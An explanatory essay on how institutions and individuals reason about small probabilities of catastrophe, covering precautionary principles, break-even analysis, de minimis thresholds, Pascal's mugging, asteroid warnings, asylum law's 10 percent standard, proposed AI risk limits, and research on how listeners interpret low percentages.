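Precautionary principles are meant for dangers whose probability is unknown or in dispute. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all versions share a three-part structure: a damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence of that harm is enough, and a remedy follows if the danger meets both conditions. A small stated probability usually belongs in the knowledge condition. Cheney and Friedman both set that condition at a 1 percent chance but attached different remedies to it.

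The strongest versions of the precautionary principle require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls them "literally paralyzing". Regulating, doing nothing, and everything in between all carry risks, so a person who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option.

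Airport security is an example of a precaution that may itself cause deaths. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that its delays and added costs led some short-haul passengers to drive instead of fly, causing 500 or more extra road deaths a year. In the years after September 11, Muslim extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. They might have killed more without the security, but anyone defending it has to count the road deaths. Waldron's review mentions a similar worry that banning genetically modified rice to prevent ecological damage could leave people in poor countries hungry.

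The break-even formula can include such dangers. If a precaution adds a probability *q* of some other loss *M*, it is worthwhile only when *prL* is greater than *C* + *qM*. For example, halving a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion is worth $5 billion. If the same precaution adds a 0.5 percent chance of a different trillion-dollar disaster, the added risk cancels the entire benefit, even if the precaution is free.

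Sunstein (2006) still defends a narrower form of precaution in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He argues this partly on the grounds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits. Both points are compatible with break-even analysis, because a planner who gave *L* its full weight and ignored the next election would not need a special principle to correct her.

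His remaining reason is uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight defined as being able to list the possible outcomes but not assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes bounded uncertainty, where people know that a probability lies within some range, from pure uncertainty, where they don't know even that. Break-even analysis often still works when the uncertainty is bounded. Suppose the official at the port knows only that the chance of an explosion is between 1 and 10 percent. The $2 billion detectors, which break even at 0.4 percent, are worth buying at any probability in that range, and the $200 billion restriction on cargo isn't worth it at any of them. She needs a better estimate only for a measure whose break-even point falls within the range, such as a $20 billion inspection program that breaks even at 4 percent.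 A speaker who says "at least 1 percent" has told her enough to decide about the detectors.

Breakeven analysis fails under pure uncertainty, when no one can assign probabilities to the possible harms. Sunstein gives the example of a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of very serious possible harms. If the harm would be $1 trillion, a regulator could calculate that a ban breaks even at a 0.09 percent chance of harm, but she would have no estimate of the actual chance to compare with that figure. Sunstein notes that some people believe AI and climate change pose uncertain risks of this kind.

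One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should presumably choose B. If she learned that A had a 99.99999 percent chance of yielding the $100 and that B would almost certainly lead to the slap, she might well prefer A.

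Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends maximin only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about what she could gain by taking the risk, and faces an outcome she could hardly accept. Many disputes about new technology are about the potential gains. A person who expects a technology to cure diseases gives up a great deal by avoiding it, and Sunstein warns against maximin when it would rule out what he calls "miracles". Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, because otherwise a chooser would have to guard against anything she could imagine. Even a rule meant for use without probabilities therefore requires a judgment that the danger is likely enough to take seriously.

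### Risks too small to consider

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a risk is ignored. For example, a regulator might disregard any chemical that gives a person less than a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of death. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that no such threshold has a place in a theory of how people should choose.

It is hard to set a threshold below which a risk can be ignored. The philosopher Martin Peterson asks why anyone should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001 percent larger. Using the natural level of a risk as the threshold doesn't help, because some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious. Nor does it help to ignore harms that scientists could never detect, because whether they can detect a harm depends on how many people are dying anyway. Scientists can identify the victims of a substance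 that raises the chance of death from almost zero to 0.5 percent. If it instead raises the chance from 10 to 10.5 percent, the substance is just as dangerous, but the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation.

Peterson's own solution is to make the threshold vague, like the boundary of "tall". Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague threshold has to depend on how many people bear the risk. Peterson thought nobody doubts that a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk is negligible, but in an imaginary population of 10^20 people, it would kill about 100 million.

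A threshold that varies with the population leads to a dilemma. Suppose that a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of death. In a town of 1,000, the chance that it kills anybody is about one in a thousand, and the council may reasonably ignore it. If 10,000 such towns do the same, the chemical reaches 10 million people and kills about ten. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the decision would have to cover the whole population, including people in the future and the other chemicals they will encounter. No regulator can predict all that, and trying to would take the work that a threshold is meant to save.

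They also argue against ignoring small risks completely. In their example, a risk analyst is ranking two playground paints by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability of harm is below the threshold for considering a risk, the analyst has to rank the paints as equally good, though one is plainly safer. A defender could reply that small risks should at least break ties. That would resolve this case, but if the safer paint costs a penny more, the paints are no longer tied, and an analyst who ignores small risks will buy the other one.

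One attempt to repair the de minimis principle replaces improbability with abnormality, so that a person may ignore outcomes that would be abnormal in her circumstances. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* argues that the problem of the two paints arises again, whichever way the threshold is defined. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice".

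The practical defense has some merit, because studying a risk costs money too. If the study would cost more than any precaution could save, an official should skip the study. But she can't judge that from the probability alone, because it depends on the expected loss.

If an asteroid impact killed all eight billion people, and a planner valued each life at $10 million, which is close to what American agencies use, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. At one chance in 100 million a year, the expected loss is $800 million a year. An agency that ignored every risk below one in a million a year would ignore this one, though it could justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on an effective defense.

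### Pascal's mugger

Without a lower limit, though, a tiny probability can justify almost any demand. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at about one in a thousand, and refuses. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the mugger is much less likely to deliver that amount, since he doubts that the man has so much money.

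At this stage Pascal can refuse, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely Pascal thinks he is to deliver. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days on average in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet. The argument works without an infinite reward, as long as the victim sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be and gives the promise a probability above zero that doesn't fall as the promise grows.

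A 1 percent chance of catastrophe is 100 trillion times as large as the probability that Pascal gave. A precaution that halves a 1 percent risk is worthwhile if the loss is more than 200 times the precaution's cost, and people routinely buy such precautions without imagining astronomical stakes. They can also check many 1 percent risks against experience. If one patient in a hundred dies during some operation, the hospital's staff will know it within a few years.

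The comparison with the mugger is fairer if a speaker, when pressed for a figure, says "1 percent" only to admit that a catastrophe is possible, perhaps because "zero" sounds arrogant. Bostrom's Pascal concedes that the magic is possible, and the mugger then presses him for an exact figure and multiplies it as if Pascal had measured it. If the speaker's considered view is closer to one in a million, anyone who multiplies her 1 percent by the loss will overstate the expected loss by a factor of ten thousand.

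Extreme stakes can also arise without magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is set in a present-day pub, where the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects what becomes of humanity.

The break-even probability, *C*/(*rL*), shrinks toward zero as the loss *L* grows, so for any fixed threshold, a large enough loss will justify a precaution against a catastrophe whose probability is below it. The planner values the lives of everyone now alive at $80 quadrillion, so even a $200 billion precaution that halves the chance of extinction breaks even at a probability of one in 200,000. If she also counts the generations who would never be born, the break-even probability falls much further. Unless she sets a limit on the loss, she can't defend any fixed threshold, whether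 1 percent or one in a billion.

She could put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be, but then she has to explain why a catastrophe beyond the limit would be no worse than one that reaches it. She could ignore probabilities below some level, as some philosophers propose for the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected prize. Lundgren and Stefánsson set such proposals aside, partly because arguments about infinite sequences have little practical relevance. That reason doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal a finite reward for his wallet. Their objections to thresholds are good, but they don't explain how Pascal could justify refusing the offer.

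The exact percentage may matter less for extinction than for smaller disasters. On the same valuation, halving a 1 percent risk would justify spending $400 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Halving a 10 percent risk would justify ten times as much. Nobody could spend either sum, so both figures justify any affordable precaution that would halve the risk, provided it creates no comparable danger. A speaker with such precautions in mind has little reason to care whether she says 1 percent or 10. The difference does matter if the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe, or if two dangers compete for the same money.

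She should also care about *r*, the share of the risk that a program removes. Against a 1 percent chance of extinction, a $2 billion program is worthwhile if it removes one part in 400,000 of the risk. For a danger that nobody has faced, it may be hard to tell whether a program removes that much or slightly increases the risk.

### What "warrants action" can mean

"Even a 1 percent chance warrants action" may mean that some action is worthwhile, which is true if any precaution is inexpensive and effective enough to be worth its cost at that probability. For a real catastrophe, such a precaution nearly always exists, even if it is only a study of the danger. The claim is therefore easy to defend but gives little guidance on what to do beyond that.

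A speaker may instead mean that any action is justified, whatever it costs. In the port example, this would be false even if the explosion were certain, because an official should still pay no more than $500 billion to halve the chance. The claim holds only if the loss is unlimited, and a person who believes in unlimited losses has to consider whether the action could cause one.

The speaker may also mean that nobody should run the risk at all. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to mean this when he calls even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe "not acceptable". The cost of the precaution is then the benefits people would have gained from the activity. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that a patient may accept a medicine with a very high risk of side effects if the expected benefit is great enough, so a probability alone can't make a risk unacceptable. If an activity carries a 1 percent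 chance of a $1 trillion loss, a fully effective ban is worthwhile when the activity's benefits are below $10 billion. If it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, such a ban is worthwhile unless the benefits exceed $800 trillion, or roughly seven years of the world's output.

That is a strong argument for a ban that works. But if only one country stops, it may remove just a small part of the risk while giving up all of its own benefits.

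## Which institutions act at a fixed small probability?

Some institutions decide in advance how likely a danger must be before they respond. Astronomers, courts and health officials have all attached a response or a label to a chance of 1 or 10 percent. They differ a good deal in whether anyone can estimate the actual chance of the danger.

### An asteroid above 1 percent

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a worldwide group of astronomers that NASA coordinates. If a dangerous asteroid is found, IAWN alerts the United Nations and SMPAG, a group of space agencies that would plan a mission to deflect it. *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* lists three thresholds that SMPAG accepted in February 2017.

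| Response | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1 percent | Over 10 meters | No limit |
| Preparation begins on the ground | Above 10 percent | Over 20 meters | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1 percent | Over 50 meters | Within 50 years |

SMPAG described 1 percent as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning people too late. It also thought that the public and governments could understand the number, and that an occasional alert would show that the network was working. These reasons concern communication, and nobody derived the threshold from a break-even probability. The threshold is the same for a 10-meter rock and a 10-kilometer asteroid, so the rule doesn't strictly require a warning about a 0.9 percent chance of losing civilization, although astronomers would surely announce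 it anyway.

The threshold for preparation on the ground is higher because astronomers can usually narrow down the "risk corridor", the strip of the Earth where the object could land, by the time the chance of impact passes 10 percent. People outside the corridor don't need to prepare.

A telescope in Chile first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. A month later, its chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032 passed 1 percent, and on January 29 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its first formal warning. IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) put the chance at 1.3 percent and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 meters, large enough to cause blast damage as far as 50 kilometers away. It also forecast that by April the chance might rise to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1 percent.

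Astronomers agree on how to calculate the probability of an impact on that date, even though it could happen only once. They measure the asteroid's position, work out which orbits fit the measurements, and see what share of those orbits hits the Earth. Three centers in the United States and Europe did this for 2024 YR4 and compared their results.

The method explains why the number rose before it fell. Suppose 12 of 1,000 possible orbits hit the Earth, a chance of 1.2 percent. If new observations rule out 600 of the orbits that miss, the chance rises to 12 in 400, or 3 percent. Later observations may then rule out those 12 as well, and the chance falls to zero. For 2024 YR4, NASA (2025) put the chance at 3.1 percent on February 18, its highest ever for an object of that size or larger, and at 1.5 percent the next day. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant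 impact risk* gives the agency's own peak as 2.8 percent.

The network had already set three conditions for issuing another formal notice. According to minutes of a steering committee meeting on February 4, published by IAWN (2025), it would issue one if the chance of impact rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view around April. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on February 24, when the chance had fallen to 0.004 percent.

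The threshold stayed at 1 percent while the estimate changed, so the network could cancel its warning without admitting that issuing it had been a mistake. The eventual result didn't show that the estimate was wrong either, since a 3.1 percent chance of impact meant a 96.9 percent chance of a miss. Cheney also set a threshold of 1 percent, but he gave officials no procedure for estimating the chance, so they had no way to tell when it had fallen below the threshold.

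The network can respond every time because it rarely has to. At the February meeting, astronomers described a 1 percent chance for an asteroid of this size as a once-in-50-years event. The response also takes few resources, only a notice and more telescope time. Planning a mission would take more, and SMPAG's steering committee decided it was too early for that, although the chance was above 1 percent and the asteroid could well have been larger than 50 meters.

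After the all-clear, 2024 YR4 still had a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon, higher than its chance of hitting the Earth had ever been. The thresholds cover only impacts on the Earth, so this did not require a new warning. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have since ruled out a lunar impact as well.

### How one in ten became a rule in asylum law

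American courts often treat a 10 percent chance of persecution as enough for asylum. The number comes from an example in a Supreme Court opinion, and the Court didn't present it as a threshold.

A person who fears persecution abroad can ask the United States for two kinds of protection. The first, withholding of deportation, bars the government from deporting her to that country if she shows that persecution is more likely than not. The second, asylum, brings greater benefits, including a path to permanent residence, but the government may refuse it even to someone who qualifies. To qualify for asylum, she needs a "well-founded fear of persecution".

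The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) concerned a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his political activities. An immigration judge had applied the stricter standard for withholding of deportation to her asylum claim as well. The Court ruled this was wrong because a fear can be well founded even if the event is less than 50 percent likely.

Justice John Paul Stevens illustrated the point with the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen's example of an imaginary country where the government kills every tenth man or sends him to a remote labor camp. Anyone who escaped would plainly have a well-founded fear of going back. Later in the opinion, Stevens wrote that the United Nations' definition of a refugee left "simply no room" for dismissing a fear because the chance of persecution was only 10 percent.

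That rules out one reason for rejecting an applicant but doesn't settle whether a 5 percent chance could also be enough. The majority expressly declined to describe in detail how judges should apply the test. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but worried that people would read the Court's long discussion as such a description. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, called the example irrelevant. "Governments rarely persecute people by the numbers," he wrote, and the immigration board had never asked applicants for a mathematical probability.

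Lower courts soon adopted the number. Later in 1987, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the case of Eric Blanco-Comarribas, who said that Nicaragua's Sandinista government had killed his father for opposing the confiscation of his property. Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1987) reported that the judges ruled two to one that he was eligible for asylum, though he did not meet the stricter standard. The court wrote that even a 10 percent chance "can be enough".

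Later sources worded the one-in-ten example more firmly. In the Ninth Circuit's *Maria A. Vado-Marenco v. Immigration and Naturalization Service*, a one-in-ten chance "satisfies" the test. An opinion excerpted in FlawFinder's *FlawCheck Citator* describes the standard for a related screening decision as "at least a 10% chance", which turns the example into a minimum. In *When Does Fear Become 'Well-Founded?'*, Chase (2019), a former immigration judge, told a radio reporter that an applicant need only show a 10 percent chance, and presented this as the standard that the Supreme Court had recognized.

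Chase defends the standard by comparing the applicant to a traveler who learns that her flight has a 10 percent chance of crashing. She can reasonably refuse to board even though the plane will probably land safely. Her decision would be just as reasonable at 5 or 20 percent, so the analogy supports a low threshold but not 10 percent in particular. In a case Chase discusses, the appeals court in New York set no number and required only "a slight, though discernible, chance of persecution".

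Hardly anyone estimates an asylum applicant's chance of persecution. USCIS's *Well Founded Fear* (2024), a training manual for the officers who decide asylum claims, repeats the example of the tenth man. It then tells officers that the decision depends on whether the facts would make a reasonable person afraid, not on a statistical probability, which is "almost never available". To judge this, officers check whether a persecutor knows or could find out about the applicant's politics, religion or other protected trait, and whether he is able and inclined to punish her for it. An officer may conclude from the answers that her chance is at least 10 percent, but the number plays little part in the reasoning.

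The threshold is also easy to change when there is no estimate to compare with it. According to a chart by CLINIC, a Catholic network of immigration lawyers, a 2019 version of the officers' lesson plan reinterpreted *Cardoza-Fonseca* in a way that implied the threshold might be higher than 10 percent.

An official who does calculate can easily choose the wrong group. In a case that the Ninth Circuit (2026) decided under the stricter, more-likely-than-not standard, an immigration judge had compared 692 documented cases of violence against LGBTQ people in El Salvador over several years with the country's population of more than six million, and concluded that the applicant was unlikely to face persecution. That comparison gives a rate of about one in 9,000, but most of those six million people were never potential victims of this kind of violence. The court ruled that the judge should have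 assessed the applicant's own chance. This problem doesn't arise in Grahl-Madsen's example, which gives only the man's country and sex, so the group's rate is the best available estimate of his risk.

Chase also complains that judges apply the 10 percent standard inconsistently. They sometimes reject a claim because the applicant's relatives have stayed behind and remained safe. He rightly points out that if each relative faces a 10 percent chance of persecution, each has a 90 percent chance of being left alone, so a relative's safety is weak evidence that there is no danger. When the persecutor is a private group, he thinks judges should ask whether there is a 10 percent chance that the government would fail to protect the applicant. This would change the standard more than he acknowledges. If she has a 10 percent chance of being attacked and, separately, a 10 percent chance of getting no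 protection, her chance of being attacked without protection is 1 percent.

Courts may now have less influence over how officials apply the number. *Building A Persecution Case After Justices' Asylum Ruling* (Lai, Farzaneh and Farzaneh, 2026) reports that in March the Supreme Court told appeals courts to review deferentially the immigration board's whole decision about persecution, including how it applied the law to the facts. The board will probably have more freedom to decide which facts establish a well-founded fear.

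### When "high" means 1 percent

In medicine, a probability threshold may determine only which word a doctor uses for a risk. Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed in 1996 that doctors describe any risk above 1 percent as "high" and any below one in a million as "negligible". He wanted all doctors to use the same word for the same risk when talking to patients.

Most people use "high" for much larger probabilities than Calman did. Berry and colleagues found in 2004 that students, and even doctors, took a "high risk" to mean a probability of around 40 to 50 percent and a "low risk" to mean 5 to 10 percent. If a doctor followed Calman's scale and called a 2 percent chance of a complication high, the patient might imagine a chance twenty times as large. A doctor who used "low" in the ordinary sense might apply it to a 5 percent risk, which Calman would have called high.

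Giving the number along with the word doesn't completely solve the problem. Olchowska-Kotala found in 2019 that people considered complications in 2 out of 1,000 patients worse when they were described as "high risk" than as "low risk". The asteroid network's notice gave both the 1.3 percent estimate and the 1 percent threshold, so readers could see that the asteroid had only just qualified for a warning. A patient who hears "high risk" isn't told which threshold her risk has passed.

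### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 Edward Teller and other physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether its heat might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all life. Arthur Compton led the bomb project's work in Chicago. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton had decided not to proceed if calculations showed that the chance of this was more than about three in a million.

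Three in a million was the limit on the risk he would accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, it meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, leaving out future generations. Buck added that the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower, so the work continued. That remark made it easy for later writers to treat three in a million as the physicists' estimate.

The physicists don't seem to have produced any such estimate. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast burning nitrogen would release energy with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. They found that the losses would be greater, so the reaction would die out. Their result was a margin of safety. To turn it into a probability, they would also have had to judge how likely they were to have made a mistake. Hans Bethe, who had done the early calculations, later insisted that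 igniting the atmosphere had never been possible.

### Proposed limits for AI

The physicist Max Tegmark has tried to revive Compton's approach for AI. In 2025, he and three MIT students recommended that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. Tegmark's own estimate was above 90 percent. The name is a little confusing, because Compton's number was the most risk he would tolerate, not an estimate of the risk. A company that calculated the constant would still have to decide how high a value was acceptable.

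The computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from the standards that regulators apply to nuclear power stations and argues that the acceptable chance of human extinction should be lower still, at around one in 100 million a year. At that rate, it would take 300 years to accumulate the risk that Compton was prepared to take with a single test.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how such limits could work. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. For example, it might forbid a company to release a system that raises the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead describes something an AI system must not be able to do without extra safeguards, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon.

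Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but much harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Testers can check an AI system's capabilities by giving it a set of tasks, although a failure may only mean that they didn't bring out everything the system can do. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates improve.

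Practice in 2026 is closer to their interim advice than to Russell's proposal. Company safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, but they choose the criteria themselves. No major government appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

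A regulator could conclude that the risk from AI exceeds Russell's limit without settling how likely extinction is. AI researchers disagree widely about the probability, but 0.1 percent and 50 percent are both far above one in 100 million. Showing that the danger had passed would be much harder. Astronomers needed a few more nights of observation to show that the chance of an impact had fallen below 1 percent. Nobody yet knows what evidence would show that an AI system's chance of causing extinction is below one in 100 million a year, so a warning triggered at that level might never be lifted, even if the system was safe.

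## Do listeners hear a low percentage as “it could happen”?

A 20 percent chance that a disaster will happen implies an 80 percent chance that it won't, but speakers usually mention only the first number. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025), a lecture on his career's research, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen gives the example of a new pandemic within ten years. A 20 percent chance of one sounds quite alarming, while an 80 percent chance of avoiding one sounds more reassuring.

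Listeners who focus mainly on the event a speaker names may take a low percentage to mean little more than that the event could happen, which is the possibility reading. In experiments, low percentages often do draw attention to the event, especially a bad one. The evidence that listeners then hear little more than a possibility is weaker, because people who focus on the event can still take account of how likely it is.

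### Two forecasts of the oil price

Teigen calls the underlying property directionality, meaning whether a statement of probability draws attention to the event happening or not happening. "Possible" and "a chance" have a positive direction, while "uncertain" and "doubtful" have a negative one.

Teigen showed in the 1980s that a phrase's direction, meaning whether it points toward or away from the event happening, is separate from the degree of probability it conveys. In the study, imaginary forecaster A said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and imaginary forecaster B said this was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought B had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a second group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster was more right, and two-thirds chose A.

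If "possible" meant 50 percent and "not quite certain" meant 70 percent, B would have scored better on the usual measures of accuracy, such as the Brier score, because B gave the higher probability to what happened. The second group apparently credited A for talking about the right outcome.

In the 1990s Teigen and Wibecke Brun devised a test of direction. They asked people to finish a sentence such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because...". People tend to give a reason for the rise, such as greater demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because...", they give a reason against it, such as the opening of new oil fields.

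Low-probability phrases can have a positive direction too. "There is a small chance" mostly prompts people to give reasons why the event would happen. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) describes positive phrases as conveying that the probability is above zero and negative phrases as conveying that it is below one. Someone who took "a small chance" to mean only that the probability is above zero would be using the possibility reading.

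In *Ambiguous Probabilities*, Teigen and Brun (2000) applied the test to percentages, with sentences like "The team has an X percent chance of success, because...". When the number was high, people mostly gave reasons for success. At 30 percent, they gave reasons for success about as often as reasons against it, even though failure was more than twice as likely. When the outcome was undesirable, most reasons were still for the event at even lower percentages. The same low percentage therefore probably draws more attention to a catastrophe than to a victory.

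But giving a reason why the event might happen doesn't show that a listener has ignored the number. Suppose an engineer says there is a 1 percent chance that a dam will fail, and a listener adds "because the spillway is cracked". The crack may explain why the chance is as high as 1 percent when most dams are safer. Another listener might add "because the rest of the structure is sound", which explains why the chance is no higher. Both could accept the 1 percent estimate while comparing it with different levels of risk.

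### Low compared with what?

In *Context affects the interpretation of low but not high numerical probabilities*, Bilgin and Brenner (2013) report five experiments that varied an event's perceived base rate, which is how common people think that kind of event is. The perceived base rate affected how people interpreted low probabilities more than how they interpreted high ones.

The base rate shouldn't matter once a speaker has factored it into a stated probability, as when a doctor considers how rare a disease is before saying that a patient has a 10 percent chance of having it. Bilgin and Brenner suggest that the base rate still leads people to start with a hypothesis, either that the event will happen or that it won't, and then look for support for it. It has less influence when the stated probability is high, because the event is then plainly likely.

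Collins and Mandel (2019) suggest in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that a 20 percent chance of a stock rising substantially may sound encouraging to an investor who thinks such rises are very rare. By the same reasoning, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would sound like a warning to people who had assumed the chance was nearly zero, but might reassure people who had feared it was higher.

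Speakers make similar comparisons when they choose their words. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people more often called a 30 percent probability "unlikely" when it followed an estimate of 50 percent, and more often called it "a chance" when it followed an estimate of 10 percent.

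When someone repeats a percentage without the conversation it came from, listeners can't tell from the number what point the speaker was making. One expert may say "10 percent" to correct a colleague who said zero, and another to correct a colleague who said 50. Their estimates match, but the first wants to establish that the danger is real and the second wants to calm somebody down.

Speakers can restore the direction by putting a limit on the number. Teigen notes in his lecture that an audience of more than 100 people may also be an audience of less than 200, but the two descriptions convey different messages. Somebody who believes the chance of a disaster is 15 percent can truthfully say either "above 10 percent" or "below 20 percent", but only the first sounds like a warning.

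### From a probability to advice

Listeners often want to know what to do as well as what will happen, and they can infer advice from how a speaker phrases a probability. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, described a woman named Marianne who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. They told one group that the treatment had "some possibility" of helping her, and nearly everyone advised her to try it. They told another group that it was "quite uncertain" whether the treatment would help, and only about a third advised her to try it. Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 percent.

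A third group received only the numerical probability, and 58 percent of them recommended the treatment. That is roughly midway between the figures Juanchich (2024) gives for the positive and negative phrases, 91 and 32 percent.

Some people may have taken the number to mean that relief was possible, and others that it was doubtful. But the result would look much the same if everyone had treated it as an estimate. Whether a one-in-three chance of relief is worth taking depends on how bad the migraines are and how risky the treatment seems. People who judge these things differently will require different minimum chances of relief, so some will recommend the treatment and others won't.

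The study is evidence against a strong version of the possibility reading. If people had heard "30 to 35 percent" as just another way of saying "it could help", the number should have led to about as many recommendations as "some possibility" did, but the recommendation rate was 33 percentage points lower.

In Collins and Mandel's second experiment, 601 people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser told some of them that the stock was "unlikely" to increase substantially over the next year, and told others that it had "about a 25% chance" of doing so. Participants thought the adviser communicated the probability more clearly with the number, but recommended whether to invest more clearly with "unlikely".

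This difference affected how much people trusted the adviser afterward. In both of Collins and Mandel's experiments, participants imagined following the forecast and then learned what happened to the stock. After a low forecast, they found the adviser who had given a number more credible than the one who had said "unlikely" if the stock rose, but less credible if it fell. After a high forecast, using a word or a number made no difference, presumably because "likely" and "75 percent" both sound like advice to buy.

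People who give a low percentage therefore seem to commit themselves to less than people who say "unlikely". This may be convenient for somebody warning of a disaster, but listeners ought to treat an honest estimate the same way, because a single rise in a stock is weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 25 percent chance of rising.

Collins and Mandel go further and argue that people judge an adviser mostly by whether the implied advice worked out. After they allowed for this, the size of the adviser's numerical error no longer predicted credibility. But their design can't show that listeners ignored the number. The advisers who used numbers gave only two forecasts, 25 and 75 percent, so the error was 0.25 when the stock moved in the more probable direction and 0.75 when it didn't. To test whether listeners cared about the number itself, the experiment would also have needed an adviser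 who said 5 percent.

### "You can fall and be killed"

When people explain risks in ordinary conversation, they rarely mention probability. Teigen, Brun and Rune Frydenlund asked people in the 1990s why activities such as mountain climbing and drinking alcohol are risky or not risky. According to Teigen's lecture, the explanations always mentioned how bad the consequences were, but fewer than 10 to 15 percent mentioned a probability or frequency. Instead, people used "can", saying that climbing is risky because "you can fall and be killed" and that alcohol is risky because "it can ruin your health".

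"Can" is true of any event whose probability is above zero, so people plainly do use statements of possibility as warnings. They may still think the probability matters. Everyone knows that a climber can fall and that a pedestrian can trip on a curb and die, yet few people would call walking to the shops dangerous. A speaker may leave out the probability because the listener already has a rough idea of it, but this explanation is less plausible when nobody has faced the danger before.

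Teigen also asked a class to imagine a lottery with 1,000 numbered tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one top prize of $1,000. He asked the students to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", and 80 percent wrote $1,000. When he then gave them "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win...", they smiled and wrote $1,000 again.

Both sentences fairly describe a one-in-a-thousand chance. Somebody selling tickets might use the first, while a friend who thinks they are a waste of money might use the second. A listener who hears only one of them learns whether the speaker favors buying a ticket, but very little about the odds.

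People also tend to use "possible" for the top of a range. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova described a sample of laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and asked how long it was "possible" for one to last. People tended to choose high or maximum values, which were rare. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) repeated the task with batteries, a diet and shrinking jeans. About three-quarters of participants chose the highest value for "possible", and most added "up to".

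Yet when the researchers asked a separate group what probability a speaker has in mind when saying it is "possible" that a battery will last three hours, the average answer was 53 percent. The highest values that people called possible occurred only about 5 to 10 percent of the time. So a resident who hears that a flood "could reach the second floor" may think the chance is about even, when the speaker was describing the worst result in a set of forecasts.

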